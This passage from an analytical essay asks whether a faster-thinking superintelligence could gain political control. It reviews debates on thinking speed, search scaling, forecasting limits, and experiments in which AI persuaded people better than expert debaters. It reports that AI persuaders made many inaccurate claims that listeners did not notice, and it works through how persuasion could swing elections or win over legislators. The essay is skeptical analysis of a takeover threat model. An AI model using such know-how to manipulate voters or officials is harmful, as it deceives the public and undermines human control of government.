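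Kelly doesn't deny that AI would speed up science, and he expects it to ask questions that no human would. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later restatement on The Technium, he adds that discoveries are often made by the most imaginative or persistent researchers, who are not always the cleverest. Persistence is an odd example, since a machine that never tires has plenty of it. Kelly (2017) put the point more cautiously, listing the idea that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems among five assumptions that lacked evidence but might come true.

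*Think Twice* (2013) collects cases in which people had everything they needed and failed to think of the answer. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears, around 100 BC, and nobody made anything as complex for more than 1,400 years. People can also infer a lot from very little information. In one experiment, half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels.

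The Napoleon example is weaker than it looks, because the participants already knew his face. They could recognize him from forty-two pixels, but nobody could have learned what he looked like from those pixels alone. A well-read AI may still benefit from prior knowledge in the same way. If it knows a senator's last 3,000 votes, it may be able to interpret one odd phrase in a press release that means nothing to a newcomer.

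Extra thinking can reveal political opportunities in facts that are already public. In 1982 Gregory Watson, a student at the University of Texas, noticed that a constitutional amendment on congressional pay, which Congress had sent to the states in 1789, had no deadline and was therefore still open for ratification. The facts had been on the public record for almost two centuries. A superintelligence could search every statute and standing order for similar oversights, and would probably find some. Acting on the discovery took Watson longer than making it, because he spent ten years writing to state legislators before the amendment was ratified.

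*Think Twice* also argues that the need for experiments doesn't fix the pace of learning. A clever experimenter can run them faster, run many at once, waste less on each and choose the most informative ones, so that ten experiments might provide as much information as a thousand. Some of this applies to politics. A campaign can test fifty leaflets in fifty towns on the same day, and a good analyst will test the two whose comparison would reveal the most. But nobody can hold fifty general elections at once, or find out how a leader will behave in a crisis by choosing a better survey question.

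The best evidence on machines that infer laws by themselves is mixed. Commenters on *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* discussed two systems from 2009. A program at Cornell University found laws of motion in measurements of swinging pendulums, and a robot called Adam, built by researchers at Aberystwyth and Cambridge, formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them. One commenter argued that if narrow machines already beat people by orders of magnitude at simple inference, we should raise our estimate of what a superintelligence could infer. That seems reasonable, but scientists had isolated the pendulums and tracked their positions before the Cornell program saw any data, and Adam had a laboratory. Both systems therefore relied on experiments, which Kelly said were necessary.

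### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Kelly's argument concerns intelligence in general, but in 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker argued about speed in particular. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) imagines an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. He offered the example as proof that "superintelligence" could mean something definite. Given the physics of 1904, the AI would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year it would have every thought Einstein would have had in a thousand years at his peak.

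The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that Einstein's genius didn't extend beyond his field. Einstein held that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself, and a faster Einstein would just have said so sooner. Pinker also cites Bertrand Russell's proposal to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombing unless it submitted to world government. This objection bears directly on the political argument, since thinking faster doesn't by itself turn a great physicist or philosopher into a competent politician.

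Pinker's second objection is that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a search that runs a thousand times faster gets only slightly further. Suppose a political plan is a sequence of moves with ten options at each step. A planner that can check a million plans covers six steps, because 10⁶ is a million. A planner a thousand times faster checks a billion plans in the same time and covers nine steps, and one a million times faster covers twelve.

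In the comments Aaronson replied that this changes the example, because a copy of Einstein would already have his talent for skipping hopeless theories before anyone sped it up. He is right about that. Good strategists consider a handful of moves and reject the rest on sight, so exhaustive search is a poor model of how they work. Pinker's arithmetic still applies to the search that remains once the hopeless options are gone. If good judgement cuts ten options at each step to two, a thousandfold gain in speed lets the search go ten steps further (2¹⁰ is 1,024). That is much better than the three extra steps possible with ten options, but far fewer than a thousand.

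The last objection is Kelly's again, that the world limits how fast data arrive. One commenter tried to measure how much this matters, arguing that a fast enough thinker could have found special relativity 43 years before Einstein because the theory it builds on was in place by 1862. This probably overstates the gain from thought alone, because in the meantime physicists had done experiments that failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, which made people take the problem seriously.

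Ernest Davis, another computer scientist in the discussion, imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejects relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. If this scientist were sped up a thousand times, Davis expects he would produce thousands of mediocre papers. Vinge made much the same point with his question about running a dog's mind at very high speed. In the same essay, he suggests that even a human mind would start to repeat itself if its capacity never grew. After a few thousand years, he writes, it would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person.

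Einstein's life offers a little evidence that more thinking time may not bring more progress. 4gravitons' *Einstein-Years* (2022), a post by a theoretical physicist, notes that his early work transformed physics, but that he then spent decades on a unified theory and, as far as the physicist knows, made no useful progress. The post attributes this to his background and interests rather than his age. It argues that they suited the problems of 1905 to 1915 but later led him to a theory that wasn't going to work. Another thousand years of work on it might not have helped.

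Aaronson allowed for this possibility but called it a radical position. 4gravitons thinks it is likely for one person but false for a community, because a century of physicists did find the theories that Einstein missed. Aaronson's conclusion would therefore hold again for a sped-up population that keeps producing new kinds of genius. This suggests that a political adviser that spends three years going over the same plan from one point of view may gain little after the first month, while one that can seriously disagree with itself may gain much more. How much the copies of one AI model differ from each other is an open question.

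### What each doubling buys

Games let us measure the value of extra thinking, because the same program can play with more or less time. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64 per cent, with a draw counting as half a win. A 200-point lead means 76 per cent.

In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had versions of his chess machine Belle play one another. Each version looked one move further ahead than the last, counting each player's move separately. Looking one move further takes roughly six times as long.

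| Steps ahead | Rating | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1235 | |
| 5 | 1570 | 335 |
| 6 | 1826 | 256 |
| 7 | 2031 | 205 |
| 8 | 2208 | 177 |
| 9 | 2328 | 120 |

Six times the search is about 2.6 doublings, so the gain fell from around 130 points per doubling to under 50. Developers of modern engines commonly expect 50 to 70 points per doubling, and less in long games, which increasingly end in draws.

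At a steady 50 points per doubling, a speed ratio of 11 is about 3.5 doublings, or 173 points, which gives an expected score of 73 per cent against an equally good but slower player. A ratio of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, or 664 points, which gives 98 per cent. The larger ratio mostly moves the faster player from winning often to winning almost always, which corresponds to the second of the four grades of control. The 98 per cent figure is generous, since it assumes that the gains don't shrink with each doubling.

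The quality of the judgement that guides a search also matters. In 2017 DeepMind reported that its Go program AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds a move, and 3,055 when it played the first move its neural network suggested. That is a large gain, but AlphaGo Zero could test each line of play on a perfect copy of the game, because the rules of Go fully specify what can happen next. Vinge credits human progress to the same ability, saying that people can run "what-if's" in their heads and so solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. A mental trial can replace a real one only as far as the model is accurate, and nobody has a complete model of how a parliamentary party behaves.

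For language models, accuracy on hard problems tends to rise by a similar amount each time the amount of reasoning doubles, until it levels off. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) kept a model reasoning by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to finish. Its score on a 30-question mathematics exam rose from 50 to 57 per cent, about two more questions, before further prompting stopped helping. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, also from early 2025, scored 71 per cent on the same exam with one attempt per question, and 86.7 per cent when it took the most common of 64 answers. Each of the six doublings from one attempt to 64 therefore added about 2.6 points on average. That gain came from parallel attempts, and a single long chain of thought might have gained more or less. Later models answer nearly all such questions correctly, so the exam is now of little use for measuring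 further gains.

More reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) found that when easy questions were padded with irrelevant details, some models became more distracted the longer they reasoned. Political news is full of irrelevant details, so an analyst who spends nine working years on a weekend's press cuttings may begin to find patterns that aren't there.

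All of these tests have checkable answers. A mathematics problem or a chess position also contains all the information needed to solve it, so the tests show how much extra thinking helps under favourable conditions. When a question depends on a missing fact, extra thinking can stop helping after the first few minutes.

### How far ahead anybody can see

A fast mind may hope to make up for missing facts by predicting them. In a chaotic system, small errors grow at a steady rate until the forecast is worthless. If an error doubles every *T* months, starts at *e* and ruins the forecast when it reaches *E*, then:

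forecast range = *T* × log₂(*E*/*e*)

The range grows with the logarithm of the data's accuracy, so better data extends it very slowly. Data ten times as accurate adds about 3.3 doubling times (log₂ 10), and data a million times as accurate adds about 20.

Suppose errors in an estimate of a party's support double every month and a forecast is useless once it is 16 points out. A forecast that starts with an error of one point lasts four months. With an error of a tenth of a point, it lasts 7.3 months, and with an error of a millionth of a point, just under two years. In a country of 50 million voters, one voter is two millionths of a percentage point, so even a forecaster who knew every voter's mind today couldn't usefully predict an election more than two years away. Longer thinking can remove mistakes in the calculation, but it can't improve the starting data.

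AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied this reasoning to superintelligence in 2023. Jeffrey Heninger used the example of a pinball table, where each bounce off a round bumper multiplies any uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, has grown about 244 million times to 2.4 centimetres, which is as large as the bumper. No amount of intelligence can overcome this limit, because nobody can measure the ball's starting position more finely than the width of an atom.

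It is uncertain whether small disturbances grow in politics as they do in pinball, and the example's one-month doubling time is made up. Some political events seem to grow from tiny causes, such as a scandal that starts with one overheard remark. But voters who drift from their party during a bad year often return before the election, and a law passed by 100 votes would still have passed if five members had been absent. Where small disturbances fade or don't change the outcome, a forecast can stay accurate for years. People also react to forecasts, however, and a party that reads that it is about to lose will change its behaviour, which can make an otherwise accurate forecast wrong.

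A party may not need to predict far ahead. If it runs a monthly poll that is accurate to one point, and the error doubles by the next one, its estimate is never off by more than two points, and it can keep adjusting its strategy. This depends more on frequent observation than on deep thought, and thinking faster doesn't make a poll finish sooner.

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Benjamin Edelman used this kind of argument against the idea that an AI would take over the world by out-planning people, or playing "3-dimensional chess". They expected AI to exceed people at many tasks with short horizons and quick feedback, but argued that the world is so unpredictable over longer horizons that extra cognitive power brings less and less advantage. A human leader who uses AI tools for short-term work, such as drafting and analysis, might therefore be able to compete with an AI that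 has long-term plans. One objection is that a long campaign consists of many short steps, and a party that does each one slightly better may be far ahead after a hundred. Barak and Edelman's answer requires the human leader to have equally good tools for those steps, so it depends on the fifth premise as much as on chaos.

### How well AI forecasts politics

Forecasting tournaments test part of this directly. They usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80 per cent to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

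The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI models with the public and with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in past tournaments. In October 2025 the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, where lower is better, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute expected them to match the superforecasters around November 2026 if that trend continued. On Metaculus, a website where people and programs compete to forecast current events, a system from the start-up Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants in the summer cup of 2025, and an AI won the cup in 2026.

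These results are in tension with a prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They thought that people are already near the limit of how well geopolitical events such as elections can be forecast, so AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans, especially teams using simple software. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own interests, which has to be tested with experiments on persuasion.

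A tournament win shows that an AI can beat hundreds of individual people over one season, with some luck involved. That doesn't refute their claim, which was about trained teams and a meaningful margin, but it does make it unwise to assume that AI will stay behind good forecasters. Their claim about headroom could still be right even if AI wins every tournament from now on. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70 per cent, and nobody could know more beforehand. A forecaster who gives the perfect answer of 70 per cent has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.22. The best possible forecast is then only 0.01 better than a fairly careless one, however much faster the AI thinks.

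An AI's strength in these contests may also come more from diligence than from deeper thinking. It can reread the news on 200 questions every morning, which no amateur with a job will do. This would help a political party that wants early warning of trouble in 200 constituencies, but many AIs working in parallel would do it just as well as one faster AI.

### The information that politics runs on

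Forecasters have to make predictions without inside access, while a politician can also call the people involved and ask them. How well an AI's extra thinking could substitute for those calls depends on what it needs to know.

| Information | How an AI could get it | What more thinking adds |
|---|---|---|
| Public record: votes, speeches, laws, accounts | Read it | Much, where the record is too long for people to read |
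| Public opinion | Infer it from past results, or buy polls and consumer data | Better use of each poll, but no more respondents |
| Loyalties: who owes what to whom | Infer some from votes, donations and careers | Something, until the clues run out |
| Private intentions | Ask, or infer roughly from past conduct | Little, and nothing if the person hasn't decided |
| Local knowledge: who matters in a town, and why | Ask people who live there | Better questions |

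Speed helps most with reading. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs about 67 hours to read a million words of committee papers, while an AI working 11 times as fast would need about six. It could compare every clause with every other and notice conflicts.

A political party can buy some of the information that thinking can't supply. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and to halve it the party must poll 4,000, however long its analysts study the first 1,000 answers. In the United States, parties can also buy voter files, which record who turned out at past elections but not how they voted, because the ballot is secret.

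Since most members vote with their party, an AI could quickly identify the few whose votes are in doubt. Suppose it finds that 46 members of a 100-seat chamber will certainly support a bill, that 44 will certainly oppose it, and that each of the other ten is equally likely to vote either way. To reach the 51 votes it needs, the bill must win at least five of the ten, and the chance of that is 62 per cent. More analysis may not improve this estimate, since some of the ten may not have decided how to vote. If the party telephones three of them and all three promise to vote yes, the chance rises to 94 per cent.

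Those three calls take perhaps half an hour, however fast the superintelligence thinks. The members may also lie, want something in return, or refuse to discuss the matter with a machine. Party whips, the officials who count and enforce votes, spend much of their time on such conversations, and members talk to them partly because a whip can do them a favour later.

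## Whether a faster thinker persuades people better

The fourth premise of the argument from speed is that an AI's thinking becomes influence, and the most direct way to influence people is to persuade them. In recent experiments, AI systems changed people's minds in typed conversation more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Speed probably explains part of that success, but the AI systems needed to be only slightly faster than people, not thousands of times faster.

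### Three ways speed could help

A fast AI could prepare each reply more thoroughly. If a debater takes 95 seconds to write a message, an AI with a speed ratio of 20 could do about 32 minutes of thinking in that time, trying out answers and guessing how the listener would react to each. It could also use its speed to put more facts and arguments into each minute of conversation. It could talk with many people at once too, but that requires parallel capacity rather than extra serial speed.

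*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of more facts per minute by making an AI write as slowly and briefly as a person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing preparation, by having some models draft at least a dozen versions of each reply and send the most promising one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) addressed talking with many people at once by estimating what it would cost to get large numbers of voters to talk to a chatbot. None of the three varied how long a model reasoned before it replied, which is the kind of preparation that the argument from speed mostly relies on.

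### AI against champions and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. In all, 6,923 online participants held 18,978 typed conversations with a human or an AI, and the researchers didn't tell them which. The first three experiments covered ten British policy proposals. Participants rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes and six exchanges. The effect is how much further their ratings moved than those of a control group, which chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

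The best four human persuaders in each expert group won prizes of £250 to £1,000, and the debaters also earned more for each conversation the closer they came to matching the AI. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the positions that everyone would argue for. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

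| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in attitude (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from a tournament of 1,154 | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 16 hours in total | 9.7 | 4.1 |

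The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. After coaching, they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead of 4.1 points comes from the coached debaters' own experiment, and on the same basis they had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

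In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The donations were real but small, and the canvassers were presumably more used to speaking than typing.

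Most of the change in attitudes didn't last. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants in the first three experiments for their views again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also asked donors to decide again after about four and a half months, when neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

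### Slowing the AI down

The elite debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added a restricted AI whose replies averaged 55 words and arrived after 92 seconds. With these limits, the AI no longer had a lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. The unrestricted AI moved people 4.2 points further than the restricted one.

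This is the best evidence that producing text faster makes an AI more persuasive, but it doesn't isolate speed, because the researchers changed the length and the delay together. A 294-word reply that took 92 seconds to arrive might have worked just as well as an instant one.

The content of the messages suggests that the AI was more persuasive because its longer messages supplied more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims in each conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness. Participants also thought the restricted AI's arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less from it, while their enjoyment fell only about half as much. However, groups that made more claims may also have differed in other ways.

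A person's reading speed limits how much an AI gains by writing faster. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, and a person reads about 250, so an AI that writes seven or eight times as fast as a debater can keep up with its reader. At 50 tokens a second, an ordinary model already writes about 2,250 words a minute, nine times a person's reading speed, so an AI that wrote a million times faster would not get its arguments read any sooner.

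Longer messages also have diminishing returns. The researchers' analysis treats persuasion as rising with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling adds about the same amount. An increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of 4.2 points. If that pattern continued, gaining another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims. The message would be nearly 6,000 words long and take 24 minutes to read, and many people would stop before the end.

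People might also be able to match the AI's output without thinking faster. A campaign volunteer with a file of prepared answers could paste and send 300 words in a few seconds. Human persuaders in the experiments couldn't do this because the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. The human persuaders also couldn't type while they waited for a reply. The size of the AI's lead partly reflects these restrictions.

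### Facts and their accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A conversation with a leading model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. After a month, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversations' effect remained. Argyle, Busby and colleagues had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), so the benefit of conversation may depend on how the AI uses it.

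Some of these models used a second AI that predicted which of 12 or 20 draft replies would change the listener's mind most. This made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but added only about 0.6 points on average for the leading commercial models, whose drafts may have been too similar for the choice to matter. The small gain gives some reason to doubt that extra preparation would make an already capable persuader much better, though drafting many replies in parallel isn't the same as reasoning about one for longer.

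Telling the model to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than half a point on average, and some well-known techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

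Models that made more factual claims also made more errors. Overall, the fact-checking system rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate. When the most persuasive version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model with every persuasive advantage they had tested would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims in a conversation, of which six or seven (30 per cent) would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the experiments contained about one inaccurate claim.

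The errors don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to supply many facts may run out of accurate ones. Listeners didn't seem to notice the errors. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

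*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could also change people's preferences between candidates. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study, reports that support for the candidate the model argued for rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points towards her, about four times the average effect of adverts tested in 2016 and 2020, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*.

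The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, and reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Facts were again among the best predictors of success. Models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones. This study and the 2025 experiments on British issues both show that AI can persuade people, but neither slowed the AI down, so they don't show how much its speed contributed.

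### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion does little for a campaign if that person doesn't act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which 14,779 British adults could sign real petitions, on subjects such as child poverty and nuclear disarmament, by entering their name and email address on a separate website. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

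Of eight strategies, focusing on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign the petition. It raised the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points, while a mixture of all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the petition, but the additional signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

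The researchers found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but they compared only 15 methods in one experiment and 8 in the other, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. If the two effects are unrelated, an AI that can deliver more facts per minute has an advantage mainly in winning over opponents, and less of one in getting supporters to turn out, which is often the cheaper way to gain votes.

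### What campaigns achieve in real elections

Political scientists have measured how well human campaigns persuade voters by contacting some voters at random and comparing them with the rest. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 such experiments with nine of their own on door-to-door canvassing. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero, though they had less evidence on television and online adverts.

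Kalla and Broockman think the effect is zero because, by election day, most voters have already heard the arguments they care about and can follow their party. Rival campaigns cancelling each other out doesn't explain the zero, since an opponent wouldn't know which voters the experiment had picked. Contact many months earlier does change minds, but the effect fades before the vote. Campaigns can also persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where there is no party label to follow. Lin and colleagues found a much larger effect on the psychedelics measure than on the choice between Harris and Trump, which fits this pattern.

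A fast AI might exploit one exception. Early in a campaign, the canvassing organisation Working America ran experiments to find out which voters responded, then concentrated on similar people. *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting did. Copies of an AI could hold many more of these test conversations at once and analyse them sooner, but voters would still have to agree to talk.

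Later work on advertising has also found small effects. Vargiu and Nai estimate that the effect on vote choice is realistically less than one percentage point. In 2020, an $8.9 million online campaign against Donald Trump targeted about two million voters in five swing states. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) found that the campaign had no average effect on turnout, but changed it by less than half a percentage point among likely supporters of either candidate.

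Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign material. Their first experiment measured support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. A chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. In the second experiment, chatbots did no better than real adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. If adverts that work this well in a survey hardly change votes in an election, chatbots may also lose most of their effect there.

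However, these chatbots barely used their speed advantage. They typically wrote 250 to 300 words per conversation, about as much as the AI in the 2026 experiments wrote in one reply, and their instructions focused on building rapport. That may be why they only matched the human material. But they were also older models, and matching a video is different from matching a person who can reply.

### Are people hard to fool?

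In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than most of us assume. He reasons that if believing others had regularly harmed listeners, they would have evolved to stop listening, so people must have ways of filtering what they hear, which he calls open vigilance. They compare a claim with what they already believe, assess the arguments for it, and judge whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart.

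Mercier also thinks that trying to overwhelm these defences makes people more stubborn rather than more gullible, because people who can't properly evaluate a message fall back on their existing beliefs. On this view, an AI that produces arguments faster than its listener can consider them should become less persuasive. He argues that mass propaganda mostly works when it agrees with what people already think. Nazi propaganda, for example, increased antisemitism mainly where it was already strong. He adds that many false beliefs have little effect on what people do.

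But the AI in the new experiments persuaded people better than any of the experts it faced. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. Mercier can accept much of this, because the AI mostly gave people reasons and evidence, and he expects good arguments to change minds. It is harder for him to explain why participants didn't notice inaccurate claims and why making many claims worked better than making a few.

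However, most of the effect had faded after ten months, as Mercier would probably expect. Beating experts is also weak evidence of how persuadable people are. If a canvasser's average effect in a general election is close to zero, an AI three times as persuasive also has an effect close to zero. I think Mercier is largely right about choices people have already settled, such as which party to vote for, but too optimistic about factual claims that listeners can't quickly check.

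### From a laboratory effect to votes

To convert an effect on individuals into votes, we also need to know how many people the AI reaches and how much of the effect lasts until election day:

change in vote share = effect on each person reached × share of voters reached × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose 10 of every 100 people who talk to an AI switch to its candidate, the AI talks to 5 per cent of voters, and half of those who switch still support the candidate on election day. The candidate's share rises by 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25 percentage points. In an electorate of 10 million, the AI talks to 500,000 people, 50,000 switch, and 25,000 still support the candidate on election day. If all 25,000 came from the main rival, the gap between the two candidates changes by twice as much, or half a percentage point.

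The table holds the effect at 10 points and varies the other two numbers. About 14 per cent of the effect remained after ten months in the 2026 follow-up, and about 40 per cent remained after one month in the 2025 experiments, so "half lasts" is roughly right for conversations held in the final weeks.

| Voters reached | 14% lasts | Half lasts | All lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 points | 0.05 points | 0.1 points |
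| 5% | 0.07 points | 0.25 points | 0.5 points |
| 20% | 0.28 points | 1 point | 2 points |
| 50% | 0.7 points | 2.5 points | 5 points |

Changes this small can decide close elections. In 2020 Joe Biden won Georgia by 0.24 points, Arizona by 0.31 and Wisconsin by 0.63. If an AI working for Trump had reached 5 per cent of voters in each state and half its effect had lasted, the gap would have shifted by half a point in his favour. He would have won Georgia and Arizona but still lost the presidency. If the AI had reached 7 per cent, the gap would have shifted by 0.7 points, and he would also have won Wisconsin and tied the Electoral College. To overturn a 10-point defeat, the AI would have to reach every voter with half the effect lasting, or half the voters with all of it lasting.

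A 10-point effect is probably too high for a choice between well-known candidates. Lin and colleagues found an effect of about 3 points in the United States, of which about a third lasted. At that rate, reaching 5 per cent of voters would raise the candidate's share by only 0.05 points. Even that estimate assumes that each one-point rise in average support means one voter in a hundred switches, but somebody whose support moves from 20 to 30 out of 100 will usually vote as before.

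Reaching 5 per cent of voters may also be difficult. Chen and colleagues ran adverts on Meta that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw them, only 73 (less than 1 per cent) wrote at least two messages. They estimated that showing such adverts to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

Each of these conversations cost $2.64, counting people who wrote only one message, and only about five cents of that went to running the model. An AI could hold 500,000 conversations at once, which would take human canvassers 58 working years at 14 minutes per conversation, but a campaign would still have to pay nearly all the cost of getting voters to take part.

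Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 for each vote gained, compared with $100 for adverts. They assumed that chatbots would keep their whole effect in the real world, but that adverts would keep only 1 per cent of the effect they have in a survey. That was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they had asked about adverts. With the experts' median answer of 14 per cent, a vote gained through adverts would cost only about $7. If chatbots also kept only 14 per cent of their effect, they would cost about $340 to $530 per vote.

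The calculation would be different for a company whose chatbot people already use, since hundreds of millions of people talk to a chatbot every week without being paid. Covert accounts, like those in the AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues warn about, might also join discussions that voters are already having. In both cases, the advantage comes from access to an audience, so a slower AI with the same access would have most of that advantage.

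### Persuading anyone of anything

Several features of the experiments make AI look more powerful than it would be in an election. Participants were paid, about £12 an hour in the 2026 experiments, so they had a reason to read long messages they might otherwise have closed. No opponent corrected the AI's mistakes afterwards. A listener may not notice six inaccurate claims in a 14-minute conversation, but a rival campaign could check them and use them to discredit the source. The studies also measured opinions, stated preferences, petitions and small gifts, but a person may feel warmer towards a candidate without changing their vote.

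Some features of the studies worked against the AI. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Most of the studies also tested only one conversation, and nobody knows whether an AI that talked to the same person every week could build up a lasting effect or whether the person would tire of it.

Even a perfectly realistic version of these experiments wouldn't show that AI can reliably persuade anyone of anything, because the results are averages across many people. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everybody moved 13 points, or that one person in five moved 65 and the others didn't move at all. The topics were also fairly easy. For the first of the 2025 experiments, the researchers picked issues on which public support was moderate, and in 2026 the debaters chose the positions they thought they could argue best. None of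 the studies asked an AI to convince people of something absurd, or to persuade them to give up a job or a large sum of money, so they can't settle whether AI can do only a little better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests.

Somebody trying to control a legislature has to persuade particular people, not just raise average support. Suppose a bill depends on three committee members who oppose it, and the AI has a 48 per cent chance of persuading each of them, as it did with opponents in the experiments. If the three decide independently, it persuades all of them about 11 per cent of the time. Real legislators would probably be harder to persuade, because they answer to their party and their voters and can ask a colleague for advice before the vote. They can also refuse to talk to the AI, which the paid participants had little reason to do.

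## Whether intelligence turns into political power

A legislator persuaded by an AI still has only one vote. To get its way reliably, the AI needs officials, parties and voters to act on its plans, including people it has never spoken to. Some critics doubt that intelligence brings this kind of obedience, however fast the AI thinks.

### Authority and trust

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel starts with a common definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. By that standard, he says, Donald Trump might be the most intelligent person alive, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. This definition counts power as intelligence, so nobody can use it to show that intelligence leads to power.

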